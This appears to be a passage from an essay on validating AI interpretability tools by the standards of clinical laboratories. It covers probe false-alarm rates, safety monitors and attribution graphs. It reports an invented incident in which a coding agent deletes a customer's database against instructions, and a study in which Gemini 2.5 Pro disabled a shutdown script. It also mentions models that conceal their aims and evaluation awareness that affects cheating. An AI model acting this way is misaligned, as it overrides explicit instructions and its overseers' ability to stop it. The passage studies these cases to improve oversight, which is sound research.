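| Traceable calibration | An accepted reference material or method | Countable behaviour; shared anchor texts | Fails for concepts inside a model |
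| Normal ranges | Many healthy people | Many harmless prompts but few models | Works for prompts to one model, fails for whole models |
| Long-run error rates | Many uses whose true answers emerge | Reviewed alarms from live monitors | Works for those alarms, fails for one-off audits |

### Requirements that carry over

Researchers can still state a tool's intended use when they study neural networks, because doing so requires no measurements. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) recommends that, before choosing what to measure, researchers declare the target, their access to the model, the size of their interventions, the range of inputs and the intended use. It also recommends reporting separately how well a tool reconstructs activations, predicts the effect of an intervention, and helps someone control the model, since success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

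Acceptance limits can come from the consequences of errors, such as how many false alarms the reviewers have time to read. But a limit is useless if the experiment can't distinguish a tool that meets it from one that doesn't. Before running an experiment, Reblitz-Richardson therefore calculates the smallest effect it could detect. In one case, the confidence interval for a ratio measured on Llama ran from −2.3 to 4.9. An afternoon's work on saved results showed that collecting more data wouldn't narrow the interval enough at any feasible sample size, because the model was already refusing nearly every request in the test.

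A probe whose score is thresholded into a yes or no resembles a qualitative assay, for which Cummings and colleagues call positive and negative controls the mainstay. For interventions, random directions make a good negative control. Reblitz-Richardson pushed Llama-3.1's activations along a direction linked to harmfulness, and 23% of its replies flipped between complying and refusing. In a later test against 20 random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while the 95th percentile for the random ones was 61% or 83%, depending on the size of the push. A flipped reply was therefore not evidence that the direction was related to harm.

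A positive control can show whether an odd result comes from the tool or from the thing it measures. When Reblitz-Richardson patched content from one request into another, Llama's tendency to refuse sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The same patch moved Llama's moral judgments consistently, so the patch was working. The inconsistent results came from requests that Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the time.

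The federal laboratory rules in the eCFR allow for cases where nobody has a sample with a known answer. If control materials aren't available, the laboratory must find another way to detect immediate errors and monitor the test over time, and must document how well that method works.

Selectivity is harder to establish. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* notes that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and cites a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text that didn't work on ordinary web text. For a harmfulness probe, the obvious equivalent of an interfering substance is a harmless prompt that sounds alarming. Shire and Kim ran 250 such prompts through the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B. At a middle layer, the frozen probe flagged 5.3% of them in the base version and 48% in the chat version.

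A chemist can predict from a molecule's structure which other compounds might react like it, but an analyst has no similar guide to what else might activate a probe and has to rely on guesses and on mistakes found in use. Cummings and colleagues address a milder version of this problem. When the ideal test materials are unavailable, they recommend more limited studies with whatever is available, chosen according to risk.

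A locked procedure must also specify how prompts are formatted for the model and which tokens the probe reads. Shire and Kim usually averaged activations over the user's message. When they instead read the last token of the formatted prompt and reselected the layer, the verdict changed for three model updates. For example, after the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1's chat model, the number of harmless prompts the probe flagged more than doubled with averaging but fell by more than half with the new settings.

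### What exact access adds

Interpretability also has advantages over the clinical laboratory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, but they add that understanding networks "remains elusive".

A clinical analyser infers glucose concentration from the absorbance of a liquid, with some error at every step. A researcher can copy a model's activations exactly, so the uncertainty begins when the researcher interprets them.

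Repeating a result exactly takes some care. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order can depend on how many other users the server is handling. According to *DiFR* (2025), software that avoids this gives identical results only if the model, the program and the type of chip all stay the same. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes the remaining variation as a tractable engineering problem. These differences may hardly matter for probes. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of chip, the activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

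Repetition helps a chemist because each reading contains some random error:

reading = true value + bias + noise

If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of σ, averaging n readings reduces it to σ/√n. Averaging does not reduce the bias, which is the same in every reading. When every run of a model is identical, σ is zero and repeating the run adds no information.

The faulty formula for attention heads, for example, would overshoot by the same factor every time. Reblitz-Richardson's revised check compares the formula's total with the true value and rejects a difference of more than 10% in either direction.

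A lack of scatter can make a result look more certain than it is. In the first test of GPT-OSS's reasoning, the model did not switch from refusal to compliance on any of seven harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the uncertainty by resampling those seven results many times. Since all seven were the same, every resample gave a rate of zero, and the interval had a width of zero. But with only seven cases, the true rate of switching could still be as high as 35%.

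The analyst needs a different method, or a case with a known answer, to find bias. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that agreement between methods that fail in different ways is stronger evidence than repeated agreement from a single pipeline. Two probes trained on the same labels would probably share their mistakes, which is less likely for a probe and an experiment that changes the model's behaviour.

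The largest advantage over clinical chemistry is the ability to intervene. An analyst can run a model twice on the same input and change a single feature in one of the runs, whereas a doctor who gives a patient a drug can't also observe how that patient would have done that day without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its Texas feature with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is direct evidence that the feature matters to the answer.

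Such experiments can still mislead if they put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered states. Few existing models meet the second condition, since developers don't usually train them with features switched off. Analysts can reduce the problem by keeping each feature within the range it shows on ordinary text.

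### Requirements that need changing

Identical runs always give the same result, so a precision study has to vary something that could reasonably have been different. Duan trained five probes for each task and layer, each on a different 85% of the training examples. Shire and Kim split their benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. For the worst Mistral update, the rise in false positives ranged from tenfold to 33-fold across the middle 95% of these splits. A single split would have given only one figure, probably somewhere in that range.

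Scores can also vary between analysts, who may choose different tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares two ways of testing a circuit, a small part of a network that supposedly does a task. One keeps the original signal only on the connections in the circuit. The other also keeps it on any further connections that start from the circuit's components, which can make the same circuit look more accurate. Suppose scores vary by 1 point between seeds and by 4 points between analysts. The total standard deviation for one seed and one analyst is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 points, and averaging over 100 seeds only lowers it to 4.0. To lower it further, the team would need more analysts or tighter instructions.

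A laboratory treats scatter between operators as part of a test's imprecision. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* is stricter about systematic disagreement between acceptable procedures, which it treats as evidence that the measurement has failed. If two analysts consistently find different mechanisms, averaging their answers makes no sense.

Revalidation has to depend more on when the model changes than on a fixed schedule. Duan recommends re-testing after any fine-tuning by default and doing a quick spot check after quantization, in line with how often each damaged the probes. The re-test also has to use the same threshold as the deployed probe, because the result can depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim found 11 tests in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved at a 1% target. In five of those tests, the rate changed by less than a factor of two at a 5% target.

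Blind trials are in one respect easier to organise than in medicine, because every team can receive an exact copy of the same model, and the copies never run out or deteriorate. But laboratory staff who know the expected value of a stored blood sample can still measure it honestly by following the procedure, whereas auditors who know that a model was trained to add chocolate to recipes will look for chocolate. The organisers therefore need a steady supply of unpublished cases. They also need a way to give outside teams access to the internals of models that developers want to keep private.

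### Requirements that fail

Traceability means a laboratory can link its result through an unbroken series of calibrations to the best available reference. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* describes how this lets different instruments give equivalent results for patients, provided the reference materials are commutable. Interpretability has no reference for a concept such as deception, so a chain of calibrations would have no endpoint.

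The lack of a traceable reference standard is less damaging than it sounds, because clinical chemistry often manages without one. US rules ask laboratories that set up their own calibration to use traceable materials "if possible". For anti-Müllerian hormone, as Ferguson and colleagues explain, calibration can't be traced to a unit of mass, although agreed international calibrators have made methods for similar hormones give comparable results. *An effective validation of analytical method* describes a test for the cancer drug bleomycin whose developers compared their standard with another producer's and found no significant difference.

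Another option is to base the reference on the part of a quantity that people can count. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* covers blood tests for fragments of tumour DNA. Many of the quantities these tests report lack an accepted reference, but laboratories can count the mutated and normal copies of a gene with digital PCR, which splits a sample into thousands of tiny reactions. People can similarly count the behavioural part of sycophancy by checking how often a model changed a correct answer under pressure.

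Shared anchor texts are somewhat more useful. When Bakker and Louizos tested probes that used them, quantization lowered the probes' performance by at most 0.4 points on average. But the anchors can't be used to determine whether "deception" is the right name for what a probe detects.

A normal range depends on results from a large healthy population, and laboratories commonly test at least 120 people to establish one. If the range runs from the lowest to the highest of n healthy results, the chance that the next healthy result falls outside it is 2/(n + 1). That is under 2% for 120 people but 22% for eight models. The 22% figure assumes that successive models resemble one another as healthy adults do, and that the first eight were known to be healthy.

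The normal-range method works well for prompts to a single model. A team can collect thousands of benign prompts and set the upper end of the range at the threshold that 1% of them exceed. Each new version of the model needs its own range, much as each hormone test does.

There are too few release audits to estimate long-run error rates for each kind of claim, but auditors can still test the particular claim they want to make.

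### A probe with a 1% limit on false alarms

Suppose a company uses a probe to select prompts for human review and is about to replace the underlying model. The limits, traffic and test sizes below are illustrative, but the model results come from Shire and Kim's test of the change from Mistral-7B's base version to its chat version.

The service receives a million harmless prompts a day, and the reviewers can read 15,000 false alarms a day, so the company accepts a false-positive rate of at most 1.5% and aims for 1%. The probe is one of several safeguards, so the company requires it to catch only 35% of harmful prompts. The probe may flag at most 10% of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

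Next, the company decides how many benign prompts to test. A probe with an actual false-alarm rate of 1.5% should have less than a 5% chance of passing, and this requirement determines how many alarms the company can allow.

| Benign prompts tested | Alarms allowed | Chance that a probe with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 60 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 129 | 99.8% |

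With 1,000 prompts, a good probe would fail two times out of three. The company instead tests on 10,000 prompts, taken from its own traffic and checked by reviewers, and uses a separate 10,000 to set the threshold. A threshold set on 10,000 prompts is typically off by about a tenth of its target, which lowers the chance of passing to about 98%.

By the same reasoning, the probe has to catch at least 736 of 2,000 prompts labelled harmful to show that its true detection rate is above 35%. It may flag at most 16 of 250 alarming but harmless prompts.

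Before the test, staff record the probe's weights, the layer, the tokens, the prompt format and the rule for setting the threshold. They also run two controls. The first checks the software by testing whether the old model reproduces its stored scores on 100 prompts. The second tests whether the probe can separate a few obviously harmful prompts from obviously harmless ones on the new model. If either control fails, staff find the fault before they look at any other result.

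With the old threshold, the probe's false-positive rate on the updated model is 15.12%, or about 1,512 false alarms where the plan allows 129, so the probe fails. The plan permits one repair, resetting the threshold on the prompts kept for that purpose. This brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the probe now catches 35.1% of harmful prompts, or 702 out of 2,000. That is just above the 35% floor but short of the 736 needed, and a probe with a true rate slightly below 35% would do as well almost half the time.

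The probe isn't validated for this use on the new model. Staff can train a new one, but this may not help. When Shire and Kim retrained their probes on updated models, the median AUROC changed by less than 0.01. The company could also postpone the update or add a second monitor. If it lowers the floor instead, it has to justify the new floor in terms of the harm from additional missed prompts, then rerun the test on new prompts.

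Suppose a later probe passes. The company then needs a rule for when to test again:

- After fine-tuning, a new model version or a change in prompt format, staff repeat the whole plan.
- After quantization, they run the benign prompts and a small sample of harmful ones, and repeat the whole plan if either result has moved.
- After a change of chip or software, they rerun the controls.
- If the number of flagged prompts changes sharply, they repeat the whole plan.

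On an ordinary day the probe flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, and chance would move that number by only about 100. If there are 12,000 alarms one day, something has changed. The cause might be the users' prompts rather than the probe, so the company would still need to re-test the probe to find out. The company also repeats the plan every six months, as laboratories do with calibration checks, because users change even if the model stays the same.

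### An attribution graph for one incident

In an invented incident, a coding agent deletes a customer's database despite an instruction to leave it alone. The log contains a warning, shortly before the deletion, that the disk is nearly full. An investigator produces an attribution graph in which a feature labelled "disk full" activates on the warning and feeds into the delete command. The company has to decide whether to rewrite its disk warnings, which it considers worthwhile if the change would prevent at least half of such deletions.

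What the graph can show depends on how the investigator made it. The usual method replaces parts of the model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network whose features each read from one layer and write to that layer and later ones. For the input being studied, the method copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. It also adds a correction at each layer and token for whatever the transcoder misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these corrections absorb every error, so the result exactly reproduces the original model. Without them, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports, a model rebuilt from transcoder outputs matches the original's top prediction on only about half of prompts.

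The investigator might want to make several claims from the graph, and they need different tests.

| Claim | Test | Can the test support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The graph accounts for the output | Compare the outputs | No; they match by construction |
| The feature made the delete command more likely | Suppress the feature in the original model | Yes, for this input |
| Disk warnings lead to such deletions | Remove the warning from similar situations | Yes, for situations like those tested |
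| The feature means "disk full" | Try texts about full disks and about other problems | Partly; untested texts may also activate it |
| The graph shows the whole mechanism | None that covers the corrections and copied attention | No |
| The agent was trying to be helpful by freeing space | None based on the graph alone | No |
| Graphs of this kind are usually right | Many graphs with known answers | No; this is one graph |

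To test whether the feature matters, the investigator has to suppress it in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, points out that the same experiment in the replacement model would agree with the graph by definition. The paper compares the influence a graph predicts between pairs of features with the effect measured in the original model.

The investigator also writes down in advance what would count against the claim. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a similar approach in work on whether models plan rhymes, where a planning feature has to predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and changing the feature has to affect the word. In the delete-command case, the "disk full" feature has to be active before the command, and suppressing it has to make the command less likely.

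Suppose that suppressing the "disk full" feature lowers the probability of the delete command from 80% to 30%, while suppressing each of 20 random features of similar strength leaves it between 72% and 84%. The investigator can read these probabilities directly from the model, so one run per feature is enough. If the "disk full" feature were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 21 only 4.8% of the time. The result therefore supports the claim that the feature contributed to the deletion.

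The company's decision needs a broader test. Staff write 40 situations similar to the incident and run each one with and without the disk warning. The agent deletes the database in 32 runs with the warning and 9 without it. The deletion rate without the warning is 28% of the rate with it, and the 95% upper bound on that ratio is 46%. Because this bound is below 50%, the result meets the requirement that the change prevent at least half of such deletions.

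The second experiment doesn't use the graph. The graph helped staff find the disk warning in a long log, but the company could act on the experiment's result even if the graph were wrong about the feature. If the suspected cause were a goal the model had learned in training, staff couldn't delete it from the prompt, and the company would have to rely much more on interventions inside the model.

Neither experiment shows that the graph is a complete explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that two mechanisms can give the same output on every test, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations. The corrections in the graph compensate for steps the transcoder got wrong, and the copied attention patterns don't explain why the model attended to the warning.

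Suppose the investigator suppresses the feature in the 32 runs where the agent deleted the database with the warning present, and the agent no longer deletes it in 20 of them. In the other 12, something else is enough to cause the deletion. This evidence justifies rewriting the company's disk warnings, but the company shouldn't tell the customer that the graph explains the deletion. To decide whether the agent also needs retraining, the company has to investigate those 12 runs and the 9 deletions that happened when the warning was absent.

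## Would a different standard suit interpretability better?

Fit-for-purpose validation could justify rewriting the disk warnings, but it couldn't explain why the company's agent still deleted the database in 12 of the runs. Researchers have proposed at least five alternatives to the laboratory's approach. Some want a stricter standard for claims about mechanisms, while others think a young field needs a looser one.

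### Beating simple methods at a practical task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out the best-known alternative in December 2025. The team starts from a safety goal, such as detecting a model that conceals its aims, and chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't examine the model's internals, and use complicated tools only when the simpler methods fail. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly argues for judging interpretability research partly by what its explanations enable people to do.

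In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown had priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

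The same approach produced evidence against sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't.

In task-based validation, the DeepMind researchers compare a method with competing methods, whereas a laboratory compares it with a fixed limit. If a monitor has to catch 90% of attacks, a probe that catches 70% is unfit for use even though it beats a prompt-based method that catches 60%. Sanchez and Yu are closer to laboratory practice because they tie accuracy to a stated task and its users, and want it reported separately for important subgroups.

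Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this approach rewards better metrics over understanding. Researchers start by tracking both what they have learned about the model and how far a safety metric has moved, but the metric gradually becomes the only measure. Interpretability tools take extra work but have to outperform methods that don't, so a project survives if it outperforms them, even if it explains nothing.

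Yogesh gives the example of the networks that Anthropic trains to describe activations in words. Nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it, so the description explains little. The descriptions can also contain hallucinations, which makes them risky to use for monitoring.

The DeepMind researchers partly answer this by noting that a task can test understanding, such as finding a hidden objective that someone else planted or predicting the effect of an intervention. They also acknowledge that a task can be a poor stand-in for understanding. A lie detector, for example, could do well on a test by catching only models that write down their intention to lie.

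### Construct validity

Psychologists can't prepare a reference sample of extraversion either, so they infer it from answers to test questions. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) suggests that measuring behaviour such as scheming may have more in common with psychology than with measuring physical quantities.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a concept gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of testable relations linking it to other concepts and to things people can observe. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this view for tests of language models. Under this view, researchers need not assume that a concept such as reasoning is a real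 cause inside the model, but they still need more than a useful score.

This standard suits quantities that are inseparable from the procedure used to measure them. Clinical chemistry has some of these too, such as the activity of the liver enzyme ALT. Laboratories measure how fast ALT drives a reaction at a fixed temperature and with fixed amounts of the other ingredients, and changing these conditions changes the result. The result is useful because it is related to other things, such as liver damage.

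Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* gives a good example from neural networks, the *induction head*, which is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model now reads "A", the head attends to the earlier B, making the model more likely to write B. Researchers can check the concept against the attention pattern, a helper head in an earlier layer, the model's performance on repeated sequences, and a sudden change in the model's error during training. A feature has much less support if the only evidence for it is the texts that led someone to name it.

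Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims that a particular component carries out a particular computation. Its *The Five Validity Types* groups the framework's 27 criteria as follows. The examples come from several of the framework's pages.

| Type of validity | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the named thing a coherent concept? | A "gender bias circuit" that also handles ordinary knowledge about gender |
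| Measurement | Can people trust the instrument? | A score of 0.48 when random vectors score 0.44 |
| Internal | Does the component carry out the computation? | Removing it damages every task, not just the one it is named after |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions? | All the tests used one kind of prompt |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the explanation? | Calling a board position that a probe can decode a "world model" |

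Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the criteria to a well-known claim about GPT-2 Small. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name.

When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The figure falls below 50% with other ways of switching off the rest of the model. The researchers gave no confidence interval for the 87% and didn't test whether removing the 26 heads also harms the model's performance on other language tasks. The verdict is "causally suggestive", the second-lowest of five levels.

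One criterion is whether independent methods find the same components. Suppose activation patching picks out 26 heads and an analysis of the weights picks out 24, with 20 in common. Their overlap is

20 / (26 + 24 − 20) = 0.67

The framework counts an overlap above 0.6 as strong agreement if the methods share no major assumptions. Two random sets of heads of these sizes would overlap by only about 0.1. But the two methods' results should also overlap more when both methods are applied to the same circuit than when each is applied to a different one. Otherwise, both methods may be picking out heads that are active in every task. The case study estimates an overlap of 0.61 for the name circuit but has no second circuit for comparison.

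Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places probes and sparse-autoencoder features at the lowest level, "proposed". Induction heads rank much higher, and only two results about toy models reach the top level.

The framework is still unsettled. *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" claims below "mechanistically supported" ones, while Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* ranks them above. The two pages also differ on whether any published result has reached the top level.

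Construct validity is a problem for task-based validation too, since a proxy task has to represent the real goal. In *Measuring what Matters*, a team with 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring problems that undermine the conclusions people draw from them.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

The 87% figure measures what happened when researchers intervened on the model. To conclude that the 26 heads are the mechanism, they also have to assume that the intervention didn't work in some other way.

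Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 how this assumption can fail. A simplified example uses an activation with only two numbers. The first is +1 for input A and −1 for input B, but no later layer reads it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. An analyst now patches A's value into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

(−1, 0) + [(2, 0)·v] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

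The patch has activated a dormant pathway by changing the second number to 1, so the output changes. When the network runs undisturbed, neither number carries the difference between A and B to the output, but the analyst might conclude from the patch that this direction normally does.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to disclose their identification assumptions, as economists are expected to. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions and the evidence for each, explain how each core assumption could be tested or what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions would change if it failed.

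To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and used a single coder, so the audit can't show how common the problem is.

In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation score for the missing assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance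 and 1 is perfect). The first audit is therefore better evidence that such sections are missing.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three kinds of claim, which they illustrate with refusal:

- *Association*: a probe can predict from the activations whether the model will refuse.
- *Intervention*: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts.
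- *Counterfactual*: on one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next. Counterfactual claims are the hardest to support because an analyst has to specify what stays fixed. Even if the analyst can rerun the same prompt exactly, the result of removing a feature may depend on whether they set it to zero or to its average value.

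In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result partly reflects word choice.

Joshi and colleagues also challenge task-based validation. Success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In their view, probes built on sparse autoencoders failed on unfamiliar data because the training data had not ruled out such explanations and so left open which features should generalise.

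### Looking before measuring

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn warned that people can measure the wrong thing very carefully. Both worked at Anthropic, where a change to sparse autoencoder training, called tanh regularisation, had looked promising on summary statistics. Researchers realised that the statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features.

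Anscombe's quartet illustrates the danger with four small datasets that have nearly the same averages, spreads and correlations. When plotted, one looks like ordinary scatter and another follows a curve, while the correlation in each of the other two depends heavily on a single unusual point. Error bars on the correlation wouldn't reveal these differences.

Olah and Jermyn argue that summary statistics work best when scientists are choosing between a few plausible explanations. A nineteenth-century physicist who compared theories of why the Sun shines would have missed nuclear physics, even with precise measurements. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether features are the right units, so Olah and Jermyn want qualitative observation to be central alongside measurement.

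They propose testing such observations for a *signal of structure*, a pattern that is too detailed to be noise and can't have come from the instrument or another source. The cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope pass this test, and they would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

The second condition is hard to meet in a neural network. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, can look very structured because the original image is. Untrained networks can mislead in the same way. Olah and Jermyn admit that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research.

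Hospitals also combine inspection with measurement. When an automated blood counter flags an unusual sample, a technician often looks at the cells under a microscope.

### Continuous community review

Lan and colleagues propose continuing to review findings after publication. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms on a shared platform. Others would debate them, and the lessons that held up would become guidelines the community could keep revising.

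The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. Currently, a reader of the original paper on the name circuit won't learn there that the 87% falls below 50% under other tests.

Lan and colleagues point to medicine's GRADE system for rating the certainty of evidence, and to MIAME, which lists the minimum information biologists should report about certain gene experiments. Their own platform has no users yet, and they say nobody should rely on such a system before it has been tested.

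Reviewers would still need a standard for deciding which results are sound, so this proposal describes an institution more than a rival standard. Lan and colleagues make a similar point about practical success. People have to agree on what it means to steer a model well before they can judge a claim that a method does so.

### How they handle the four differences

The table compares each proposal with the clinical standard on the four ways in which interpretability differs from laboratory work.

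| Proposal | No stable quantity | Changing models | Evaluators adapt the tool | Few repeated uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Better: only the task's outcome has to be comparable | Similar: repeat the task on each model | Worse if researchers choose the task after exploring | Similar: still needs cases with known answers |
| Construct validity | Better: relations define the quantity | Better at spotting a change in meaning, but slower | Similar: researchers state in advance what would refute the claim | Worse: needs more evidence and gives no error rate |
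| Causal assumptions | Better: shows when the data fit several answers | Better: states what must hold for a result to transfer | Better at exposing choices, but doesn't prevent them | Similar: adds no new cases |
| Qualitative inspection | Better at finding what to measure | Better at noticing something new | Worse: offers little protection | Better for discovery, worse for error rates |
| Community review | Similar: has no quantity of its own | Better: people can revise old claims | Better: outsiders can repeat the work | Better if teams share cases |

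The advantage of construct validity when models change is clearest for evaluation awareness, which seemed to affect cheating much more in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1. A team that had defined awareness partly by its link to cheating would have to retest that link in the new model, and would notice the change.

Task-based validation is weakest when evaluators adapt the tool. The DeepMind researchers let people explore first and then find a task their insight helps with. That is reasonable for research, but a result on a task chosen this way needs to be confirmed on new cases.

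Statistics can help by putting error bounds on tests of causal claims, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does. Unlike ordinary bounds, these remain valid while analysts refine their hypotheses and keep checking the results.

None of the proposals does much to fix the shortage of cases with known answers. Even if a claim met all 27 of Mechanistic Validity's criteria, a company couldn't use that result to work out how many false alarms its reviewers would face.

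### Conflicts and common ground

A tool that works for unknown reasons can pass a practical test and fail the standards for explanations. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of ROME, a method for changing facts stored in a language model. Its interventions have strong effects, but there is only weak evidence that they change the place where the model stores the fact. Someone who only needs the model to give a new answer might accept ROME after testing for side effects, but an auditor who wants to know where the model keeps its knowledge should not accept it.

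Qualitative research conflicts with rules about stating predictions in advance. Mechanistic Validity keeps a claim at "proposed" unless researchers said beforehand what would refute it, including the metric, threshold and dataset. Hooke's first drawing of cells would have stayed at "proposed", but Olah and Jermyn would accept it as a discovery because the pattern was so striking. The two approaches are compatible if researchers treat a striking observation as exploration and then run a trial with the prediction and analysis fixed in advance.

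For causal claims, the standards mostly call for the same experiments. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* combines several of them. In its procedure, researchers register a prediction and test it blind on models they haven't used before. They then intervene with proper controls, vary the strength of the intervention, and check whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. Most of these steps have counterparts in clinical laboratory validation.

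Standards for explanations can also require less than the strongest possible evidence. Joshi and colleagues let the requirement depend on the task, which is close to fit-for-purpose validation. Sorting activations into two classes only requires recovering them in a form where a straight boundary can still separate the classes. Steering a model may require finding the right group of directions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element.

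### What a good measuring device needs

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has asked what makes a thermometer useful. It gives a single number that people can compare, interpret in the same way, and use to predict what will happen in many situations. For example, if a thermometer shows that one object is hotter than another, the first will cool and the second will warm when they touch.

Someone could instead train a neural network to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel to the touch. This would save people the trouble of touching things but be much less useful to science than a thermometer. Wentworth attributes most of a thermometer's value to the discovery that one number can predict so much.

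The five proposals can help researchers check whether they have found such a number, but they can't replace it. Descriptions of activations in words aren't as simple to read as a thermometer, because two readers can interpret the same sentence differently. A probe's score is a single number, but researchers usually know only how well it predicts the label used in training, and the right threshold can move when the model changes.

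Induction heads come closer. Researchers can calculate how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. That number helps predict how a model handles repeated text, and researchers have found the same attention pattern in many models. But an auditor can't use it to determine whether a model is deceptive.

A comparable measure of deception would have to predict how often a model misleads people, on new kinds of prompts and in new models. Wentworth warns that researchers have to discover which quantities have this predictive power and can't choose them. Deception may be several unrelated processes that people call by one name, and auditors would then need a separate measurement for each.
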